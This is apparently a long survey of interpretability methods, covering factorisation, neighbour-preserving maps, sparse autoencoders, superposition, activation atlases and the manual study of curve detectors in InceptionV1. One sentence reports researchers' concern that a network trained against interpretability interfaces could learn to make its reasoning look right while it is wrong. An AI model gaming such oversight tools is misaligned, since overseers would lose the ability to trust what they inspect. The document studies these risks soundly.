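One group is ears with fur, and it is twice as strong at position 2 as at position 1. The other is wheels, which appear only at position 3. Both are easier to name than "ears and fur minus wheels". NMF suits layers that use the rectified linear function, because their activations are also never negative. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that ruling out negative numbers makes the groups seem more independent and meaningful, though less efficient at representing the activations.

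Grouping saves numbers only in larger tables. In this example, two groups take 12 numbers, while the original table has nine. But for module 4d of InceptionV1, six groups reduce the 103,488 activations to 4,344 numbers.

Using too few groups can leave whole objects out of the description. If the analyst asks for one group in the example, the best choice is ears with fur. It reproduces the first two rows exactly but puts zeros in the third, which leaves out the wheel. The squared error is 9 out of a total of 34, but this does not show whether the wheel decided the label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests factorising the attributions instead of the activations when the analyst wants to know what caused a label. A wheel that affected the label would then have more weight in the factorisation, provided the attributions were accurate.

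### Maps that keep neighbours together

PCA and NMF describe each input as a weighted sum of components. UMAP and t-SNE instead plot inputs in two dimensions and are designed to keep those with similar activations close together.

For every pair of inputs, t-SNE calculates a closeness pᵢⱼ from their activations and a closeness qᵢⱼ from their positions on the page. It scales each set of values to add up to 1 and then moves the points to minimise

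Σ pᵢⱼ × log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Separating two close neighbours adds a lot to this sum, because pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ is small. Placing two unrelated inputs near each other adds much less. The map therefore shows which inputs are neighbours more reliably than how far apart clusters are. UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked inputs are close and others are further apart. In both kinds of map, the axes have no meaning of their own.

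A two-dimensional map of activation space inevitably distorts some distances. Suppose four inputs each activate a different single neuron, with an activation of 1. Every pair of inputs is then √2 apart in activation space. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, so the map must place some pairs closer together than others, and these differences don't reflect anything in the network.

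The map also depends on the method's settings. In t-SNE, the perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours each input has. If it is too low, a featureless cloud of points can break into what look like separate clusters. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, argue that having to tune such settings makes it hard to compare layers of different sizes fairly. They add that these maps are useful mainly when the activations are well organised and match what the viewer already expects, and that otherwise the viewer may see only a blob.

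They instead measure neighbourhoods in the original activation space. For each input, k\* is the rank of the nearest neighbour that belongs to a different class. If the 59 photographs closest to a picture of a dog all show dogs and the next one shows a cat, k\* is 60. The class forms one cluster if k\* is high for most dogs, and several small groups if it is low. Kotyan and colleagues tested this on 16 classes of 80 photographs each and found that the pattern varied a lot between classes. But k\* discards the distances, and it requires class labels, so it can't reveal a kind of object that nobody has labelled.

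### Activation atlases and tuning dimensions

In 2019, Shan Carter and others combined a neighbour-preserving map with activation maximisation to make activation atlases. They ran a million images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the channels at one random position in each image. They placed the million sets of activations on a flat map, divided it into a grid, and averaged the activations in each square. For each average, they synthesised an image that produces similar activations. In the resulting sheet of small pictures, similar pictures are generally close together.

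Unlike pictures of single neurons, an atlas shows combinations of neurons that occur in real images. However, an average can fall between two quite different things, and the synthetic images still depend on regularisers. The reader also has to find the patterns. In the atlas for module 4c, Carter and colleagues found three paths by hand, along which the pictures changed in how many fruit they showed, how many people they showed or how blurry the foliage was.

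Dey, Taylor and colleagues tried to find such paths automatically in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They borrowed the term "tuning dimension" from neuroscience for an attribute of the input that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons. To test which method recovers these attributes, they built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed only in the angle of the edge, its frequency, and whether it ran from dark to light or light to dark.

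PCA found two of the three attributes but missed the angle. NMF found none, and neither did locally linear embedding, a method that preserves neighbours. Only independent component analysis (ICA) found all three. It looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, and the directions don't have to be at right angles. NMF's failure shows that groups which are easy to name in one setting may be useless in another.

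ICA also did best on the first two layers of InceptionV1. An earlier study of individual neurons led Dey and colleagues to expect seven attributes in each layer, such as a contrast between green and red. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first and one in the second. But the researchers decided for themselves what each row of images showed, and they acknowledged that this could lead to confirmation bias. Interpreting one dimension took them about two minutes, and they had no clear list of attributes to look for in the later layers.

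### Three features in two neurons

PCA can fail completely even when the features are perfectly tidy. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, A, B and C, as directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.50, 0.87)
- C = (−0.50, −0.87)

These are the neurons' sums before the rectified linear function, so they can be negative. One feature is active at a time, always at the same strength, and each is active a third of the time.

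The average activation is (0, 0). The first neuron's variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and the second's is (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5. The covariance between them is zero because the contributions of B and C cancel out. The variance is therefore 0.5 in every direction, including those of A, B and C, so PCA can return any two directions at right angles. Together these explain 100% of the variance, but they don't identify the three features. ICA doesn't solve the problem either, since it also returns at most two components for two neurons.

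Researchers call this arrangement superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. Later neurons can still separate the features. To detect A, a later neuron can multiply each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of A and add the results. The sum is 1 when A is active and −0.5 when B or C is active, and the rectified linear function turns −0.5 into 0. The same method works for B and C.

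The arrangement depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together. If A and B are both active, their activations add up to (0.50, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are active, their activations cancel out to (0, 0). Small networks trained on artificial data store features in superposition when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. This makes superposition a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons in large networks, which have far more features to represent than neurons.

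Superposition isn't the only possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three others. The simplest is that features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent dogs as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but there are only two features, so they fit without overlapping. If dogs and cars occur independently and one varies more than the other, PCA will find both directions. The other two possibilities are that a feature isn't a direction, or that the network represents combinations without using separate features.

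### Why sparse autoencoders add directions

To find three features in two neurons, an analyst needs to describe the neurons' activations with a longer list of numbers, more of which are zero. Sparse autoencoders produce such a list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models to find the overlapping directions that superposition would produce.

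A sparse autoencoder converts the activations x into a longer list of codes h, then uses the codes to rebuild the activations:

h = ReLU(E × x + b)

x̂ = D × h + c

The columns of D are the dictionary, and each one is a direction in activation space. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × Σ hⱼ

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the codes, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the codes by making the directions longer. Later versions limit the number of active codes in other ways.

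In the example with 120-degree features, a dictionary of the neurons' axes (in both directions) needs codes of 0.50 and 0.87 to rebuild B, which total 1.37. A dictionary that contains B needs a single code of 1. The penalty is therefore lower for A, B and C than for the neurons' axes, although both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. PCA doesn't make this distinction because its objective doesn't depend on how many components are active at once.

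Each input now has three numbers instead of two, but only one is active. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this approach to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. It only loosely counts as dimensionality reduction, but it has the same aim, since a person has to read only the few features that are active on a given input.

### Whether people find directions easier to read

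The direct evidence in vision models mostly favours directions over neurons, although the advantage is often modest. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variance, while it takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to account for the same share.

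PCA was bound to do better in that comparison, because no other set of 42 directions can account for more of the variance. Dey and colleagues' ablation test is better evidence. They removed components or neurons in order of variance, and in most layers the network's accuracy fell faster when they removed components. This suggests that the high-variance directions also contribute to the network's accuracy, at least in AlexNet.

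They then made a row of images for each component and neuron, running from low to high values. Twenty-two people saw each row beside a shuffled version and picked the one that changed smoothly. In every layer, participants did better on average with components than with neurons. However, recognising a smooth change is easier than naming it, and a component that mixes ears, fur and the absence of wheels could pass this test.

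In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used NMF in a much larger study with 481 participants. For each of 80 neurons in ResNet50, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorised the whole layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then chose between two photographs, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, with nine strongly activating photographs and nine contrasting ones as references.

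They were right 83.5% of the time for directions and 78.8% for neurons. But participants could answer some questions using a shortcut. If all the contrasting photographs showed monkeys, for example, they could choose the photograph without a monkey. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for contrasting photographs from similar categories. The gap widened, with participants right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for neurons. In VGG16, an older network, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%. People found directions easier to interpret in deeper layers than in earlier ones, but there was no reliable trend for neurons.

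This design probably favours directions slightly, because the researchers chose the most prominent of ten directions and the photographs had already been filtered using one neuron. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly solved the problem of easy questions and that they tested just two networks. They did check that the directions influenced the output about as much as the neurons did, so the directions' advantage didn't come from choosing readable ones that the network ignores.

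The choice between neurons and directions can even change which network looks easier to understand. Participants found the neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16 about equally readable, but ResNet50's directions were easier to read than VGG16's. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition and measure how closely each direction d lines up with a single neuron:

alignment = (√p − (sum of the entries of d) / (length of d)) / (√p − 1)

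Here p is the number of neurons. With four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) has an alignment of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50 spreads its directions over more neurons. This is consistent with more superposition but doesn't prove it, because directions can be spread out without superposition. For example, the dog and car directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) each use both neurons, although the layer has room for both directions without overlap.

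### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Some evidence for sparse autoencoders is weaker than it looks. Colin and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's 2023 comparison of features and neurons, a single author of the paper rated all 162 of them.

Colin and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders because training them is sensitive to the choice of settings. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can also contain directions with negative entries, which point to activations that a layer with rectified linear units cannot produce. NMF rules out negative entries, but it can't be used on layers with negative activations, such as the one in the 120-degree example.

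By 2026, critics had also shown that sparse autoencoders can find readable directions in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some saliency maps had failed the same kind of check. This may happen because text contains many sparse, overlapping features, which random weights largely preserve. Some directions in trained models clearly come from what the model has learned, but the usual summary scores often can't show whether a given autoencoder has found them. Researchers therefore need to compare a good score with one from a random network.

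Other researchers have questioned whether explaining language models requires a new dictionary of features. Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because circuits made of neurons seemed to need too many parts. After making two changes to the method for finding circuits, researchers found neuron circuits as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. This weakens the claim that neurons are too tangled for tracing a computation, though it doesn't make the neurons easy to name.

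### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A description that works well on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by putting simplified activations back into the network and checking whether its predictions stayed the same.

The researchers trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In self-attention, each position has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers, and takes most of its information from positions whose keys match its query well. The researchers fitted a singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to 1,000 training sequences and used it to compress the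 queries and keys.

A simplified version of the model that used only four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on new sequences with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. An analyst who studied only those four dimensions would have underestimated what the model could do. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters caused the same problem.

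Dimensionality reduction can miss activity on new inputs because it chooses which directions to keep based on the data used to fit it. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) on the training data. One component explains all the variance, so the analyst drops the second neuron. If a new input gives (2, 5), the simplified model treats it as (2, 0), and nothing in the original fit indicated that this could happen.

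But fitting to the training data is only part of the explanation. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made the model take information only from the single best-matching position, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified model was faithful except on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where it did slightly better than the original, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original model.

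The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java functions, and the simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger when the model had to use one precise piece of information, such as which bracket to close, and smaller when several nearby clues suggested the same answer. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the test is good for models of any size, especially for predicting failures in situations the training data didn't cover.

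### Directions that correspond to words

Analysts can also choose directions by their effect on the output instead of by variance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) does this for Claude models. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not they appear in its output.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. The method measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. It averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

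J = average of (∂ final residual stream / ∂ residual stream at this layer)

Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final layer into word scores gives one direction for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Each direction is already labelled with its token, unlike principal components and sparse autoencoder features, which have no labels at first.

There are more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so together the directions may span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore keep only the points they can reach by adding non-negative amounts of a few directions, usually 25 or fewer. They call this set the J-space. It isn't a subspace in the usual mathematical sense. In the 120-degree example, unrestricted combinations of A, B and C fill the whole plane, but if only one can be active and its amount can't be negative, the result is three rays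 from the centre.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that item with one for another item. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. The inside part typically made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, so an analyst who kept only the directions with the highest variance might have discarded it.

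Some of this result follows from the method, because it chooses directions by their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tested other behaviour. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list of words at several layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the lists were mostly unreadable. The basic method also has no direction for a concept whose name takes more than one token, and most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

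## Combining the three methods, and the work left to the analyst

A direction in activation space is easier to use than a neuron only once an analyst has a picture of what activates it and an estimate of how much it affected the output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined the three methods to provide both for a single photograph. In one example, GoogLeNet classifies a photograph of a Labrador retriever puppy with a kitten.

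### Pictures instead of channel numbers

A list of module 4d's 528 activations at the position of the puppy's ear would be almost useless. In Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan give "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a statement that is unhelpful even to experts.

A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a synthetic image of what excites that channel and sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest activation. For the part of a photograph showing a dog's ear, the first entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The analyst can then see both what each channel responds to in general and how strongly it fired on this photograph, which neither the image nor the activation shows alone.

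It still has 528 entries for each of the 196 positions in the module. For an overview, the researchers synthesised one image for each position from all its activations and arranged the images in a grid that matches the photograph. They sized each image by the strength of its activations. Grids for early layers show mostly edges, and grids for later layers show shapes and parts of animals.

### Finding what raised the score

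The grid doesn't show which of these detections affected the label. People usually use a saliency map for this, but the researchers had two objections to such maps. A single pixel means little by itself and changes with the lighting, and an ordinary map covers only one class at a time. They therefore applied attribution to the hidden layers instead.

Attribution by position adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position. The researchers did this for all 1,000 classes, then used dimensionality reduction to condense each position's 1,000 scores so they could display them as one map. They laid this map over the grid of synthetic images, combining all three methods in a single diagram. A reader could also select a position and see which parts of other layers it was connected to.

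Attribution by channel sums each channel's contributions over all positions. It can show that a floppy-ear detector supported "Labrador retriever" while other channels supported "tiger cat". When the reader points at a channel, a heatmap shows where in the photograph it fired.

Both kinds of sum lose information. Suppose two channels make these contributions to the score for "Labrador retriever":

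| | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Kitten's head | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The position totals don't show that the puppy's ear mattered more than its fur, and the channel totals don't show that the fur channel helped in one place and hurt in the other. Even both sets of totals together aren't enough to work out the original numbers, because contributions of 2 and 2 on the puppy and 1 and −3 on the kitten would give the same totals. In that case, the puppy's fur would matter as much as its ear, and the floppy-ear channel would be responding to the kitten as well.

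Factorising the layer's activations produces groups that combine channels with locations in the image, such as "ear and snout, on the puppy's head". Each group gets a synthetic image, a heatmap and an attribution, and the groups are few enough for a person to read them all. To follow the groups from layer to layer, the researchers changed the factorisation so that earlier groups would combine neatly into later ones. They weren't confident in their formula and expected a better one to replace it.

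### A grammar of interfaces

The researchers presented these diagrams as examples of a much larger set of possible interfaces, which they described with a grammar. Each element of an interface has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as synthetic images or an ordinary chart. Each element also has a layer divided into neurons, positions, channels or groups, which they call a substrate. Operations filter the content or carry it to another layer.

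In these terms, the diagram that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" takes the channels of module 4d, presents them as synthetic images, filters them by their attribution to the two classes, and adds a heatmap on demand. The grammar makes it easier to think of diagrams that nobody has built. For example, the researchers suggest treating training photographs as another substrate, so a reader could ask which of them did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire.

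The grammar describes what someone can build, but doesn't guarantee that the result is accurate. Errors also accumulate when one method depends on another. If the pictures suggest the right meaning for 80% of channels, the attributions have the right sign for 80%, and the errors are independent, both are right for only 64%.

### Limits the researchers stated

The article calls its interfaces speculative and discusses whether readers should trust them. One limit is that the many channels with small effects take hours of auditing to understand, and their combined effect can be large. Suppose the ten strongest channels in module 4d each add 0.3 to a score and the other 518 each add 0.01. The ten strongest contribute 3 in total and the rest contribute 5.18, so a reader who stops after ten misses more than half of the total.

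Grouping makes the amount of reading manageable, but the researchers acknowledge that every grouping discards some information. Each set of groups describes only one image, so an analyst who asked for six groups in each of 100 photographs would have 600 groups to name. The analyst would also have to decide whether the "ear" group in one photograph is the same as the "ear" group in another.

A semantic dictionary also relies on a channel keeping the same meaning from image to image. If a polysemantic channel responds to both cats and cars, the dictionary might show a picture of a cat next to an activation that a car caused. The researchers suggested showing several varied pictures for such a channel, or building the dictionary from directions instead of neurons. They had similar doubts about attribution. Before drawing the maps by position, they smoothed GoogLeNet's noisy gradients and cancelled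 out the checkerboard patterns, which affects what readers see.

They also raised the possibility of using the interfaces during training, so that people could reward a network for making decisions for the right reasons. But they warned that the network might then learn to make its reasons look right in the interface even when they were wrong.

### The decisions that remain

Google released code that reproduces the article's diagrams at the click of a button. An analyst who wants to explain a new result still has several decisions to make, usually in this order:

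1. Which layer to examine. Module 4d contains parts of animals, while an early layer would make the same photograph look like a collection of edges.
2. Which unit to use: a neuron, a channel, a position, a direction or a group.
3. Which regulariser to use for the synthetic images.
4. How many groups to ask for. Too many bring back the problem of having too much to read.
5. What to call each unit.
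6. What hypothesis to form about how the units produced the output.
7. How to check the hypothesis, and what result would show that it was wrong.

A computer can help with the first four by trying many settings, but someone still has to say what makes one setting better than another. The last three depend heavily on what the analyst happens to notice. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for inspecting activations, designed with more than 15 engineers and researchers at Facebook. The paper illustrates this dependence on the analyst with an imaginary user, Susan, who has trained a network to sort questions into six types. The network often misclassifies questions about numbers.

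Susan opens the last hidden layer because it was informative in other models she has worked with. A table of activations shows clear differences between the six question types, but a two-dimensional map of the same layer shows them mixed together. She reads some of the misclassified questions and notices that many begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" Questions that ask for descriptions often begin the same way. She selects all the "What is" questions, sees no clear pattern in their activations, and suspects that the network hasn't learned to tell them apart.

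The tool draws each view, but the analyst gets the idea about "What is" from reading the questions. Someone else might have noticed their length or subject first. To check the idea, she also has to judge by eye whether the activations look scattered.

The engineers told Kahng and colleagues that inspecting examples one by one could be tedious. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady made the same complaint seven years later in *iNNspector* (2024). The three network developers they interviewed disagreed about whether this work was worth doing. Some wanted summaries and had no interest in activations, while others described problems they could solve only by looking at activations in detail.

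### How two analysts can disagree

Two analysts can describe the same neuron differently even if both use the software correctly. The photographs that most strongly activate channel 3b:379 of InceptionV1 include many clocks. An analyst who starts with these photographs might label the channel "clock", while one who starts with synthetic images might label it "curve". If the channel detects clocks, it should respond to a square clock but not to the rim of a plate. If it detects curves, it should do the reverse. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and concluded that the channel detects curves.

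Other disagreements are harder to settle. Neuron 4a:406, in the next module, responds to upward curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles. They cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, because this part of the network lies between abstract shapes and real objects.

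People also differ in how readily they see patterns. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an early language model, and looked for a shared pattern. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another found 23 patterns in 40 directions. They didn't all examine the same directions, which may explain part of the gap, but they also often disagreed about whether a set of sentences had a pattern.

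The patterns an analyst finds also depend on the choice of text. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that the BERT study found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. An analyst who had used only one collection could have described a consistent pattern that did not hold in the others.

Human labels are a poor standard for judging other methods because annotators disagree. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared various methods' descriptions of neurons with the human-written ones in the MILANNOTATIONS dataset. Describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" scored better than any of the methods. The paper suggests that the human descriptions were too noisy and inconsistent, and concludes that the dataset is unreliable for such comparisons.

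*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (Mostafa and Mondal, 2021) avoids visual judgement by measuring how far neurons that fire together form separate communities. This measure is closely related to a network's accuracy during training. It gives every analyst the same answer, but it doesn't explain what any neuron detects.

Two analysts who think they are studying the same network may be studying slightly different ones. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared the original InceptionV1 with a copy converted for a different software framework. The conversion had slightly changed one type of layer, which significantly altered the network's behaviour.

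### What selecting clear examples does to the evidence

An article has room for only a few neurons, and analysts naturally choose the clearest ones. Suppose an analyst studies 50 neurons, understands ten and illustrates five of those. Readers see five clear neurons, but the analyst understood only one in five of those studied. The illustrations could look the same if the analyst had understood 45. They show that readable neurons exist but not how common they are, so readers also need to know how many neurons the analyst studied and how many of them were readable.

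Analysts can also choose settings after seeing the pictures they produce. If each of ten settings independently has a 10% chance of producing a picture that seems meaningful by luck, the chance of getting at least one such picture is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An analyst who publishes only the best picture may not realise how much luck was involved.

The selection often begins before anyone looks at a particular neuron. The 2018 diagrams use GoogLeNet partly because its neurons seemed meaningful. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. These are sensible reasons for choosing a first case, but they make it risky to generalise from the results. Gorton says that the examples in the paper seem representative, but that this has not yet been tested systematically.

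Hand-picking doesn't always have a large effect. Borowski and colleagues' participants found hand-picked channels only slightly easier to interpret than random ones. Choosing neurons at random before looking at them would remove the doubt about whether the selection skewed the results.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* blames over-reliance on intuition for misleading conclusions about saliency maps and single neurons. It recommends using intuition to find a hypothesis, then stating it clearly enough that a test could disprove it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) warns that in interpretability "it is difficult to be rigorous and easy to mislead yourself".

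### The cost of reading every neuron

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 6,400 MLP neurons in each of its 48 layers, 307,200 in total. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the same total for GPT-2, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) confirms that the model was GPT-2 XL.

If an analyst spends five minutes on each neuron, reading them all takes 25,600 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is almost 13 years for one person. The total depends heavily on the time per neuron:

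| Time per neuron or channel | 5,488 channels in InceptionV1's modules | 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 183 hours | 10,240 hours |
| 5 minutes | 457 hours | 25,600 hours |
| 4 hours | 21,952 hours | 1,228,800 hours |

Dey and colleagues took about two minutes to interpret one direction in an early layer. Cammarata and colleagues first expected to finish their ten curve detectors in a 40-hour week, which would have meant four hours for each.

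These figures leave out the connections between neurons. Any MLP neuron in a transformer can affect neurons in every later layer, which gives about 46 billion pairs in GPT-2 XL. Most of these connections are probably weak, so an analyst might check only the ten strongest from each neuron. At one minute per connection, this would still take about 50,000 hours, twice as long as reading the neurons. Connections between polysemantic neurons take more work to check. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the analyst has to consider 25 possible connections between meanings.

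Analysts can answer some questions without reading every neuron. To estimate what share are readable, they can check a random sample of 400, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each and is accurate to within about five percentage points. An analyst investigating one output can start with the neurons that affected it most.

Sampling is much less useful for finding something rare. If only ten neurons in GPT-2 XL did something that worried the analyst, a random sample of 400 would have about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. The amount of work is therefore a serious problem mainly for claims about the whole network, such as the claim that it contains no neuron of a certain kind. GPT-2 XL is also very small by 2026 standards.

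### Ten curve detectors

The studies of curve detectors in InceptionV1 are probably the most thorough manual work on any group of neurons. The ten neurons, all in module 3b, each respond most strongly to curves at a different angle. Cammarata and colleagues spent months trying to show that curves cause these neurons to fire, that the curve's size, colour and texture matter little, that the neurons have no unrelated second function, and that together they cover every angle.

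"Curve Detectors" began with synthetic images, which always showed curves, even with a diversity term. It then examined photographs from across the activation range of neuron 3b:379. Curves at the neuron's preferred angle produced the strongest activations, flatter or misaligned curves produced weaker ones, and curves facing a very different way produced the most negative pre-activation sums.

Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, as curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, or images with no curve. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron fired strongly. But the neuron also fired, usually weakly, on many images he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves.

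Cammarata had found subtle curves hard to judge because looking at so many curves gave him afterimages. When the researchers used attribution to visualise which earlier neurons had made 3b:379 fire, they found faint curves in many of the disputed images. They concluded that the neuron was better at spotting curves than he was. This may be true, since attribution is reliable from one layer to the next. But it also means the researchers resolved a conflict between the blind labels and their theory by doubting the labels.

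They also had to decide how much weight to give weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on each of 100 images without curves and 50 on each of two images with curves. Curves appear in only two of the 102 images but account for half of the total activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation of 3b:379. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

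Drawings gave the researchers more control than photographs. Simple drawn curves produced activations as high as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and sharp angles produced weaker responses than rounded ones. When the researchers rotated photographs, one curve detector gradually stopped firing as the next one started. One weakness they found was that barely visible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

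*Curve Circuits* (2021) went further and used the weights to explain how the network builds curve detectors out of detectors for lines and edges. It then presented a version of the circuit with all of its around 50,000 weights chosen by hand. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles in roughly the same way as the originals, but handled colour and texture less well.

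Rebuilding the detectors is the strongest evidence in the two studies, because it would be very hard to do with a mistaken idea of how they work. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a rare second function that drawn curves would never trigger. The neurons also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the markings around a clock face, and none of the proposed explanations for this is a clear favourite.

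Cammarata and colleagues spent months on their work, but they argue that this doesn't make the approach hopeless for a whole network. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that synthetic images and photographs are usually enough to do so, which supports an estimate of a few minutes per neuron. However, a first glance could also have suggested that neuron 3b:379 detects clocks or that 4a:406 detects upward curves, and it took further work to find out which first impressions were right.

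### Curve detectors that the neurons didn't reveal

The ten neurons leave gaps between their preferred angles. Cammarata and colleagues thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, helped fill them. In 2024, Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find directions that closely match the known curve neurons, and others that respond to curves at the missing angles. The network detects the curves at those missing angles using combinations of neurons.

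Gorton also split a double curve neuron into three main directions. Two responded to one angle each, and the third still responded to both. The third might have been a flaw in the autoencoder, so Gorton trained two more with stronger penalties on activity. The direction for both angles became weaker and the other two became stronger, which suggests that the neuron combines separate features.

Months of careful manual work had missed these directions because the researchers were studying individual neurons. Even so, Gorton relied on that work for evidence that the directions detect curves, using the drawings and charts of preferred angles that Cammarata and colleagues had developed. Sparse autoencoders produced the candidates, but a person still had to interpret them using photographs and synthetic images.

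### The case for looking

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that words are a poor substitute for pictures of what a neuron detects. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and what surrounds them. Labelling them all "floppy ear" hides those differences. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, and a network may learn features for which people have no concept.

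Someone who looks without a list of expected answers may also notice a feature that nobody thought to include. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They eventually realised that these neurons help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background, and named them high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that curve detectors were less surprising, because researchers had already found them in animals' brains. A program that could only choose from a list of objects, textures and colours would not have found the right description for the high-low frequency detectors.

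Olah and colleagues also defend this kind of work against the charge that it is too qualitative to be scientific. They compare it to the discovery of cells, which began with drawings of what Robert Hooke saw through a microscope. They add that claims about small circuits are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

This is a good argument for looking at neurons, but a weaker one for relying on what one person sees. To test a prediction, the analyst has to state what the neuron should respond to, which usually means describing the picture in words. With the high-low frequency detectors, likewise, a person noticed something odd, described it, and could then draw new images with fine detail on one side to see whether the neurons fired.

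## What ties the methods to particular architectures

Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and floppy-ear detectors were all found in InceptionV1, which leaves open how many of the methods work on other networks. A method depends on an architecture if it needs a property that other architectures lack. Without that property or a substitute for it, the method either can't run or gives meaningless results. If a method runs on a new network but works badly until someone finds better settings, it only needs retuning.

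| Method | What it needs | InceptionV1 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | A record of activations | Yes | Yes |
| Activation maximisation | An input that can change in small steps | Yes | Yes for images, no for text |
| Heatmaps by position | Positions in the layer that match places in the input | Yes, by design | Often, because the network learns to match them |
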